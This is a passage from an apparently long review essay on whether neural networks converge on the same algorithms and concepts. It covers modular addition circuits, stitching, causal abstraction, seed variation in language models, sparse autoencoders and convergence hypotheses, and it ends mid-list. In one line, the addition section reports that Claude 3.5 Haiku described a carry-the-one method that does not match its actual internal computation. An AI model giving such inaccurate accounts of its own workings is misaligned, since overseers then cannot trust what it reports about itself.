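Their results also partly support comparing activity. When random noise disturbs the weights, the networks with the lowest expected error have small hidden activity and small output weights. For a given task, all of these networks have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Minimising the total size of the weights also fixes the pattern, though not always to the same one. Requiring robustness to noisy inputs or good performance on new data does not fix it. Weight decay favours small weights, so similar activity in two modular addition networks is probably more informative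 than the elephant example implies, although the proofs cover only networks without ReLU.

By this criterion, the clock and the pizza match. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same disc in the neuron inputs of Models A and B. The logits of both kinds of transformer also formed a thick ring, because the strength of the activity depends on the distance between the two inputs. The logits of the concatenating networks were closer to a thin circle.

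### Interchangeable parts

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's intermediate results:

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer and freeze their weights.
2. Connect the front of one to the back of the other through a new layer.
3. Train only the new layer, then compare the accuracy of the combined network with that of the network that supplied the back.

The new layer should translate between the networks without solving the task itself. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) therefore recommends a layer that can make non-trivial translations but adds little complexity.

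*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different starting weights. Joining the two networks at any layer caused almost no loss of accuracy, even when they had learned from entirely different images. This is good evidence that the networks represent images in compatible ways.

Successful stitching is weaker evidence that two networks take the same steps. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that a layer can replace every proportionally earlier layer of another network, not only its neighbours as the researchers had expected. Later layers evidently keep enough information for the stitching layer, which connects the two networks, to reconstruct an earlier stage. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) adds that results depend on the stitching layer's design and position, and that training this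 layer makes the results less stable.

There appears to be no published stitching test on clock and pizza networks, but the formulas suggest how one would turn out if both networks used a circle of the same frequency. Their embeddings would be interchangeable, because both place the numbers on this circle. Their results just before scoring would also be interchangeable, because the pizza's doubled angle points in the same direction as the clock's summed angle. The stage in between would not be. For 2 + 4 modulo 7, the pizza's midpoint lies at 154.3°, while the clock computes 308.6° directly. If the pizza's doubling step received the clock's point, it would produce 257.1° (after removing a full turn), which is the position of 5 instead of 6.

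Stitching may fail even between two clock networks if they use different frequencies. A linear layer can't turn a circle of one frequency into a circle of another, because the numbers are in a different order around each circle. Stitching could succeed only by amplifying faint traces of other frequencies. If it failed, the test would classify two networks as different even though both sides of the dispute regard them as using the same algorithm.

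### Finding a program inside a network

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network implements a proposed program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that the network's states must translate into values of the program's variables, and that changing the network's states must have effects that correspond to those of making the matching change in the program.

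One of their examples takes four bits and asks whether x₁ = x₂ has the same truth value as x₃ = x₄. A natural program computes a variable P, which records whether x₁ equals x₂, and a variable Q, which does the same for x₃ and x₄. It then compares P and Q. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the bits are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so together these neurons hold P. The following test confirms this:

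1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. Only the left pair matches, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 1 and record the activity of the two neurons.
3. Repeat the original run, but give the two neurons the recorded activity.

The program predicts that the answer will change to yes, because P and Q are now both false, and the network's answer does change. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps with the predicted effect is the interchange intervention accuracy. This test is stricter than correlation because the network must use the variable as well as contain it.

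Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activity in new coordinates, and swap some of those coordinates. A method called distributed alignment search finds the map by training it. The result depends on which maps the researchers allow. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a circuit computes P and, separately, computes the final answer from all four bits. It never computes Q, and changing P alone has no effect on its answer. But P and the answer together determine Q, so an invertible map can translate this circuit into the program with P and Q.

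*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under intervention alone does not show where a network represents each variable. Constructive causal abstraction is stricter and also requires a separate block of the network for each variable.

### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria single out one explanation. The network they trained on XOR had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for an exhaustive search.

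They first found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. For each part, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, which gave 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per part. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate programs and searching for places where the network might implement them. Both programs passed the interchange test perfectly, at a combined 159 locations.

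As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but did not remove the ambiguity.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same program in two locations as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four input pairs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But the two candidate programs that passed were different from each other. The ambiguity also occurred in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each reproduced those layers' output. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

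Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this ambiguity matters, since an explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough even if it is not unique. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But the ambiguity is serious for someone who wants to know whether two networks share an algorithm, because if both networks pass the test for both algorithms, the test can't show whether they differ.

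### When the map does the work

A flexible enough alignment map can make almost any explanation succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every input produces a distinct state in every layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that produces it. The map can then assign each input's state whatever value the algorithm requires.

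Sutter and colleagues found such maps in experiments. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed program had a single variable for the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the program matched language models with random weights in 100% of swaps. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task.

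Allowing only linear maps helped, because they came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's own performance. But some networks store information in non-linear ways, and a linear map could miss it. Testing the maps on names absent from their training data also helped, because the flexible maps failed this test. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalization and prediction.

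*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., November 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead too. For example, a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects might also have a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can have a coordinate that runs diagonally between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping this coordinate's value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman also moves the model along the verb direction, which can change "is" to "are". The test then wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

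Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a correct explanation must pass the interchange test, but passing it is not enough. Defenders of the method had answered a similar earlier objection by pointing out that its explanations still allow prediction and control. That is reasonable if control is the goal, but it does not establish which algorithm the network runs when nobody intervenes.

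### Comparing sets of networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion that does not require knowing the algorithm. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare networks A and B, they do the following:

1. Make a variant of A by altering parts that don't matter for the task.
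2. Check whether A's activity is closer to the variant's than to B's, up to a linear transformation.
3. Do the same with the roles of A and B reversed, and repeat with many variants.

If A and B share an algorithm, B should be about as close to A as A's own variants are. The score is 1 if the two networks are indistinguishable by this comparison and 0 if a network's own variant is always closer to it than the other network is.

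Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that detect duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program had high scores. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting programs. The score can therefore reflect degrees of similarity, which fits the intuition that two ways to sort have more in common with each other than with counting.

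However, these networks came from known programs, not from ordinary training. The method also relies on linear similarity, so it might count two clock networks with different frequencies as different algorithms. Sun and Toneva argue that researchers must choose a level of description before asking whether two networks are equivalent, because a definition of equivalence that doesn't specify a level has absurd consequences.

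### Verdicts on the clock and the pizza

Under causal abstraction, whether the clock and the pizza count as the same algorithm depends on the level of description. At a coarse level, the program has one variable, the sum. If we replace either network's entire combined state with the state from another pair of inputs, the network gives the other pair's answer, so both networks implement this program.

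A finer program has one variable for each frequency, and every frequency has an equal vote on the answer. Take an ideal clock and an ideal pizza that add modulo 7 with the frequencies k = 1 and k = 3. Both get every sum right. Now run 4 + 4, which equals 1, but replace the state at k = 1 with the state from 0 + 3. The formulas give these logits for the two leading answers:

| Network | Logit for 1 | Logit for 3 | Answer |
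|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.78 | 1.62 | 3 |
| Pizza | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 |

The clock changes its answer to 3, but the pizza doesn't. The numbers 0 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the k = 1 circle, so in the pizza their vote has only 22% of its full strength. The finer program therefore describes the clock but not the pizza, which needs an extra variable for the strength of each vote.

Models A and B are not ideal, and no one appears to have published a test that swaps single frequencies between runs of these networks. The closest evidence is from Zhong and colleagues' one-circle tests, where the correct logits depended on the distance between the inputs in Model A but not in Model B. This suggests that the two networks would also respond differently to a swap.

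The next table collects the verdicts. "Inference" means that the verdict follows from the formulas and not from an experiment on trained networks.

| Criterion | Same algorithm? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Yes | Published test (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Logits | No | Published test (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Shape of the activity at the neurons' inputs | Yes | Published test (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) |
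| Effect of small changes to the embeddings | Usually no | Published tests (both teams) |
| Stitching at the embedding or just before scoring | Yes, if the frequencies match | Inference |
| Stitching between those stages | No | Inference |
| Sets of networks (Sun and Toneva) | Unclear, and sensitive to frequency | Inference |
| Causal abstraction with one variable for the sum | Yes | Inference |
| Causal abstraction with one variable per frequency | No | Inference, with indirect support from the one-circle tests |

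### The case for each level

People routinely describe algorithms coarsely. Geiger and colleagues use the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and a training run also needs a particular learning rate. All three descriptions are correct, and changing the learning rate does not create a new algorithm in any useful sense. McCracken and colleagues treat the differences between the clock and the pizza as details of this kind. Their template correctly predicted how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus across several network designs, whereas a description that included every detail of one network would not apply to another.

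The finer description has also led to successful predictions. Only the clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, so Zhong and colleagues predicted that networks without a strong tendency to multiply would more often learn the pizza algorithm, and their experiments with different attention rates supported this. The finer description also matters for modifying a network. In the example modulo 7, someone who knew only that both networks combine votes from several circles could not predict which one would change its answer.

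The coarse description can therefore predict what a new network will broadly look like, but not the effect of changing one part of it. The clock and the pizza are "the same algorithm" when described as a program with a single variable, but probably not when described as a program with one variable per frequency. Swapping one frequency at a time in Models A and B, using a linear map and pairs of numbers not used to fit it, would directly test whether they differ under the second description.

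## 2024 to 2026: how far language models differ between training runs

Two networks that have grokked modular addition give the same answer to every question, so any meaningful difference between them is a difference of method. Language models are harder to compare. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text, which none of them does perfectly, and two training runs produce models that disagree on many predictions. An internal difference may therefore reflect a different mechanism for the same behaviour, or just different behaviour. Researchers also can't yet decode a whole language model, so they compare selected parts, often with tools whose results vary even when the model stays the same.

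### Similar scores, different answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of English language models, to measure the effect of the random seed. With the original models, this gives ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same hyperparameters and the same documents, about 300 billion tokens. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the documents, so differences between the runs can't be attributed to one or the other.

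Accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely depended on the seed, except in two runs at the largest size, whose loss had spiked during training. The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If a question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option 62.5% of the time.

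Models can disagree in this way even if their mechanisms are the same. Small models often give competing answers similar probabilities, so a slight difference in the logits can change which answer ranks first. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well for every seed. The same information is therefore available in every run, but the classifiers can't show how the model uses it.

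Unfamiliar inputs can reveal differences in mechanism that ordinary tests miss. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed used for this training. On ordinary test sentences, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs in which the subject and object are swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A copy that scores 0% probably relies on the words the sentences share, while one that scores 66% must use word order to some extent. The test shows that the copies work differently, but finding out how each one works requires examining its internal computations.

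### Attention heads that form on schedule but in different layers

Attention heads are among the easiest parts to compare because their attention weights mean the same thing in every run: how much each token draws on each earlier token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched nine Pythia seeds at each of four model sizes for heads that attend mainly to the immediately preceding token.

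In every run, such attention emerged after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, and its growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. But the location of these heads was less consistent, and in the 14-million-weight models they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons, so moving a head within its layer doesn't change the algorithm. Moving it to another layer is a larger change, because layer 4 works on the results of layer 3. This could still be a minor difference in implementation, with the same operation happening one step later.

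Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split in a task that involves meaning. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the adjective determines whether the lamb is food or an animal. They scored how well a model separates such senses by testing how well its internal distances between uses of a word predict people's judgements of how related those uses are. In the original 14-million-weight model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the adjective. When one or both were disabled, the model lost a share of its score that was, on average, about 21 percentage points larger than when other heads in that layer were disabled.

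Rivière and Trott then examined nine more seeds. The head that attended most strongly to the adjective was in layer 3 in roughly half of them and in layer 4 in the rest. In every seed, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They suggest that models with the same architecture may use different mechanisms for the same ability. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they disabled heads only in the original models. They also say the runs were trained on the same sequence of tokens, but the documents were shuffled differently across the PolyPythias runs, so the starting weights may not be the only cause of the differences.

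The two studies may also have found some of the same heads. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the original model attended mainly to "of" instead of "friendly", so it evidently attends to the previous token, whatever it is.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 26 designs of small language model, with 50 seeds for each design of two, four or eight layers and 5 seeds for each of twelve layers. Their score for a head works as follows:

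1. Record the head's blending weights on a fixed set of prompts.
2. Find the head in the same layer of another run whose weights are most similar, by cosine similarity.
3. Repeat for all the other runs and average the results.

In one eight-layer design, the average match score was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Most designs had a similar dip in the middle layers, and it was stronger in deeper models. Part of the dip may come from the method, because heads in the early and late layers are much like their neighbours and so are easy to match well, while those in the middle are the most distinctive. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the dip is not simply due to heads moving to another layer.

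Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, varied much less between runs than the heads did. In deeper layers, the unstable heads influenced the output more than other heads in the same layer, so they are not just idle parts. Weight decay made the heads considerably more stable. This fits the theoretical results on small networks, in which a preference for small weights narrows the choice among equivalent solutions. However, blending weights describe only which positions a head draws information from, not what it does with that information, so none of these scores compares complete mechanisms.

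### The same layout with different heads

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared how four training runs of a small language model organize their predictions. The model has 3 million weights and two layers with eight attention heads each. For every head and every token in its context, they calculated the susceptibility, which measures whether small changes to the head's weights that make the model worse overall also make that token less likely. If they do, the susceptibility is negative, and the head is probably helping to predict the token. If it is positive, the head is hindering that prediction.

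Each token thus gets 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues used UMAP to turn these numbers into a map on which tokens with similar numbers are close together. In all four runs, the map was a long, thin shape with the same kinds of token in the same regions. For example, word endings were on one side, and words that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text were on the other.

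Induction heads do this copying. If "the cat" has appeared before and the current token is "the", an induction head finds the earlier "the" and raises the logit of "cat". It depends on a previous-token head in the layer below. Different heads performed these two functions in the four runs. The table numbers the heads in each layer from 0 to 7.

| Run | Previous-token heads, first layer | Induction heads, second layer |
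|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Two runs used a pair of heads for each job, and the other two used a single head. The numbering of the heads is arbitrary, but reordering them cannot remove this difference. All four runs ended up with a distinct region for spaces that follow other spaces, which suggests that the model counts them. This region separated from the rest of the map during training and later rejoined it in only two of the runs.

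Wang and colleagues describe the shared layout as one "ontology of token patterns" across all seeds. The evidence for this is weaker than the maps suggest. In the run they studied most closely, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variance in the susceptibilities, and it mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole promote or suppress a token. The researchers also defined the eight token categories themselves. Different runs treat these categories similarly, but they could still differ in finer distinctions.

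### How much circuits vary within one model

Comparing whole circuits across seeds would be closer to the work on modular addition. The usual methods for finding a circuit search a model for the components, or the connections between them, that matter most for a task. Before attributing a difference between two circuits to the seed, researchers need to know how much the circuits found in a single model vary. Papers from 2026 suggest that they vary a great deal.

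*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits found by two search methods. It measured overlap as the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same model and task, circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

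Even one method can give different results when repeated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports three independent searches under each of five conditions. Of the connections that belonged to only one condition, 87% to 89% appeared in just one of the three searches. Of those common to all five conditions, 60% to 82% appeared in all three searches. These shared connections were nearly sufficient on their own, giving the correct token 72% to 107% of the probability that the full circuit gave it, and the probability changed across the layers in almost the same way. Most of the apparent differences between circuits were therefore noise, and the circuits shared one mechanism.

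Some of the variation within a model is probably real, however. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on variants of the same task, such as sentences with different numbers of people. A circuit found on one variant often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. The median overlap between two circuits' connections was 0.45 when neither worked on the other's variant and 0.54 when both did. This difference is small, so the failures are better evidence than the overlap that one model can use several mechanisms for what people regard as a single task.

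Low overlap between the circuits found in two models trained from different seeds would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that the models use different algorithms. A fair comparison would use the same method and inputs for both models and check whether the circuits differ more between seeds than between repeated searches of one model.

### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

The same problem affects the most popular tool for finding features in language models, the sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that researchers train on a finished model's internal activity. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites the activity h at any moment as a sum of a few of them:

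h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F

Here e₁ to e_F are the directions, b is a constant, and the numbers z₁ to z_F measure how strongly each direction is present. Nearly all of these numbers are zero. One common type of autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest values, such as 64 out of 16,384, and discards the rest. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each one stands for something a person can recognize, such as legal citations or adverbs of frequency.

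In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that represents it in the sum. For a 160-million-weight Pythia model and a dictionary of 32,768 features, 42% were shared. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and a dictionary of 131,072, 30% were shared.

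The language model never changed in these experiments, so the differences come entirely from the autoencoders. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a feature can be understandable even if another autoencoder would not find it. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, an average of about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

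Later work is more encouraging about the features that most affect a model's predictions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. Deleting unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features because they were active less often.

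Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different autoencoders occupy much the same region of the model's activity, even though the individual directions differ. Much of the seed dependence therefore seems to come from autoencoders dividing a shared region in different ways.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose another explanation, that a model's activity does have one correct set of features and a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common ones first. They also report how many features matched between two autoencoder seeds at three dictionary sizes for Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a whole text into a single vector.

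| Dictionary size | Features active at once | Features matched | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matched features falls but their number rises 38-fold, as expected if larger dictionaries reliably find the common features and then add rare ones that depend on the seed. The drop at the largest size may also come from the doubling there of the number of features active at once, since Paulo and Belrose had found that raising this number reduces agreement. If unstable features are rare but real, a large enough dictionary should eventually make them stable, whereas if they are arbitrary divisions of a shared region, it might not. The figures in the table don't show which explanation is right.

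As with circuits, finding different features in two language models doesn't necessarily mean that the models differ. Two autoencoders trained on the same model may share no more than half their features, so models from two training runs could be identical even if their autoencoders share only half.

### Three accounts of how language models add

Addition allows the most direct comparison with the small networks. Three teams have explained how language models add, and their explanations seem at first to conflict.

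*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that models including GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is carried out by neurons that respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180 or an answer with a particular remainder, and raise the logits of the answers that fit it. No single neuron identifies the answer, but the neurons' combined effect is usually largest for the correct one. Disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a given sum reduced accuracy much more than disabling other neurons.

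In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a method much closer to the clock algorithm. They found that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for a number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every 10, the model would add the angles 216° and 324° to get 540°. This is the same position as 180°, which represents numbers ending in 5. The line and the circle that repeats every 100 give the approximate size of the sum.

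In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the same sum using parallel paths. One path estimates that the total is around 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked for its method, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

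The heuristics and the helix are better understood as different descriptions of one mechanism. Both teams studied GPT-J and the same Pythia model, so differences between models can't explain the conflict between their accounts. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 10 is most active for answers with certain last digits, so it looks like a heuristic about remainders. A neuron that responds to the straight line looks like a heuristic about size. Similarly, in the pizza networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each neuron responded to a range of directions, but together the neurons computed a continuous angle.

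The two readings still predict different errors. A collection of heuristics should fail mostly on sums that few of the heuristics cover, whereas a precise clock should have similar error rates on sums of similar size. Real models may be somewhere in between.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to classify. Its two paths match the line and the circle that repeats every 10 well, but Anthropic's researchers describe the path for last digits as a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of digits, rather than as the addition of angles. This could be a real difference between models, or it could come from the tool, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that would tend to break a smooth circle into separate features. The model's weights are not public, so other researchers can't check it for a helix. None of the three teams compared seeds, and their results do not establish that language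 models learn different mechanisms for addition.

### The same picture from differently organized networks

Networks that draw pictures provide the clearest demonstration that two networks can produce the same output but differ in internal order. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take the coordinates of a point and output its colour, so that each network encodes one image. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which random variations to keep. They used gradient descent to train other networks of the same design to produce the same images.

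The networks produced nearly identical pictures in different ways. In the bred network for a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to parts of the face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles related parts of the image separately, and "entangled", because unrelated parts affect each other.

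The researchers changed the weights and saw different effects on the output. This is better evidence of different internal algorithms than a difference in neuron activity, which can arise between networks that work in the same way. But the networks had different histories as well as different starting points, so the result reflects the search method more than the random seed. Visitors to the website also selected the skull through a long series of simpler pictures, while gradient descent aimed at the finished image from the start. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models are fractured in the same way, and that this limits how well they generalize and learn new things. The networks they examined, however, are far smaller than any language model.

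## 2021 to 2026: the claims that learned concepts converge

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have fractured internal representations. Other researchers are more optimistic, and argue that capable systems come to represent the world in much the same way however people build them. Two influential versions of this view are the natural abstraction hypothesis of 2021, which is about concepts, and the Platonic representation hypothesis of 2024, which is about how similarly a model represents different inputs.

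### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the first of these in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). His argument starts with physics. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, in a box of balls that bounce without losing energy, chaos amplifies small uncertainties about their motion until the only predictable quantities are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, which never change.

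Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and learning systems learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's interest in the question comes from AI alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people rather than particles, so an AI system that shared these concepts would be much easier to direct. He regarded the hypothesis as an empirical claim and wrote that the tools for testing it did not yet exist.

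In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader objected that the success of short summaries in science shows only that useful abstractions exist, not that there is a unique set of them. Another cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail between two others. Sailors trained on charts picture the route from above. Although both groups were solving the same problem, they had great difficulty understanding each other.

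Wentworth replied that minds need not use all the same abstractions. For example, people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. He claimed that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow can't have slightly different ones. His version of convergence is therefore rather like weak universality, with each mind using some concepts from a common set.

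### Natural latents

Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts translate into another's. A latent variable is something that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose that an agent observes two things, X₁ and X₂, and explains them with a latent variable Λ. The theorem involves two conditions:

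- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Suppose the socks in a pair always have the same colour, and flaws in one sock are unrelated to flaws in the other. The colour is a natural latent because you can learn it from either sock and it accounts for everything the socks have in common.

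Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the socks but use different latent variables, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short. Bob's variable satisfies mediation, so it must determine any information the socks share, including their colour. In the other direction, Bob can use a complete description of either sock as his variable, since each description satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each description alone, which is the redundancy condition.

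The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob uses the complete description of the left sock, Alice can't work out the sock's flaws from the colour. But if both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other, and the two differ only in their labels.

The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The more common outcome nearly satisfies redundancy, because it is usually the same in both batches. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which outcome was more common in the first batch, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

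The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agents must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to divide their observations into these two parts, and have latent variables that explain the whole connection between them. A natural latent must also exist, and often it doesn't. For example, two single flips of the biased coin have no natural latent. The flips are correlated, since heads on one makes heads on the other more likely, but neither flip is enough to determine the bias. All four combinations of heads and tails are possible, so only a constant can be read from each flip separately, and a constant can't explain the correlation.

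The theorem also does not establish that training produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity for passing on information should tend to use a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. They cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, among other work, as evidence that neural networks converge in practice.

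### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. The shadows stand for the training data, such as photographs and text.

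Huh and colleagues define a representation as a rule that turns each input into a vector. They describe it by its kernel, the table of dot products between the vectors of every pair of inputs. Two models can have identical kernels even if their individual coordinates don't match, for example when one model's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's. The hypothesis is therefore that different models increasingly represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

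They tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions:

1. Give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
2. For each image, find the ten other images whose vectors are closest to its own.
3. Do the same for its caption among the other captions.
4. Count how many of the ten neighbours are the same, divide by ten, and average over all 1,024 pairs.
5. Repeat for every combination of layers in the two models and keep the highest score.

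Better language models agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest agreement was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning the models shared 1.6 of the ten neighbours on average. For unrelated models, a single comparison would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still unexplained. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that solved more of 19 classification tasks had more similar representations.

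The strength of the trend depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole table of similarities, and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

They suggest three causes of convergence:

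- Many tasks: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves fewer possibilities.
- Larger capacity: if there is one best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to reach it.
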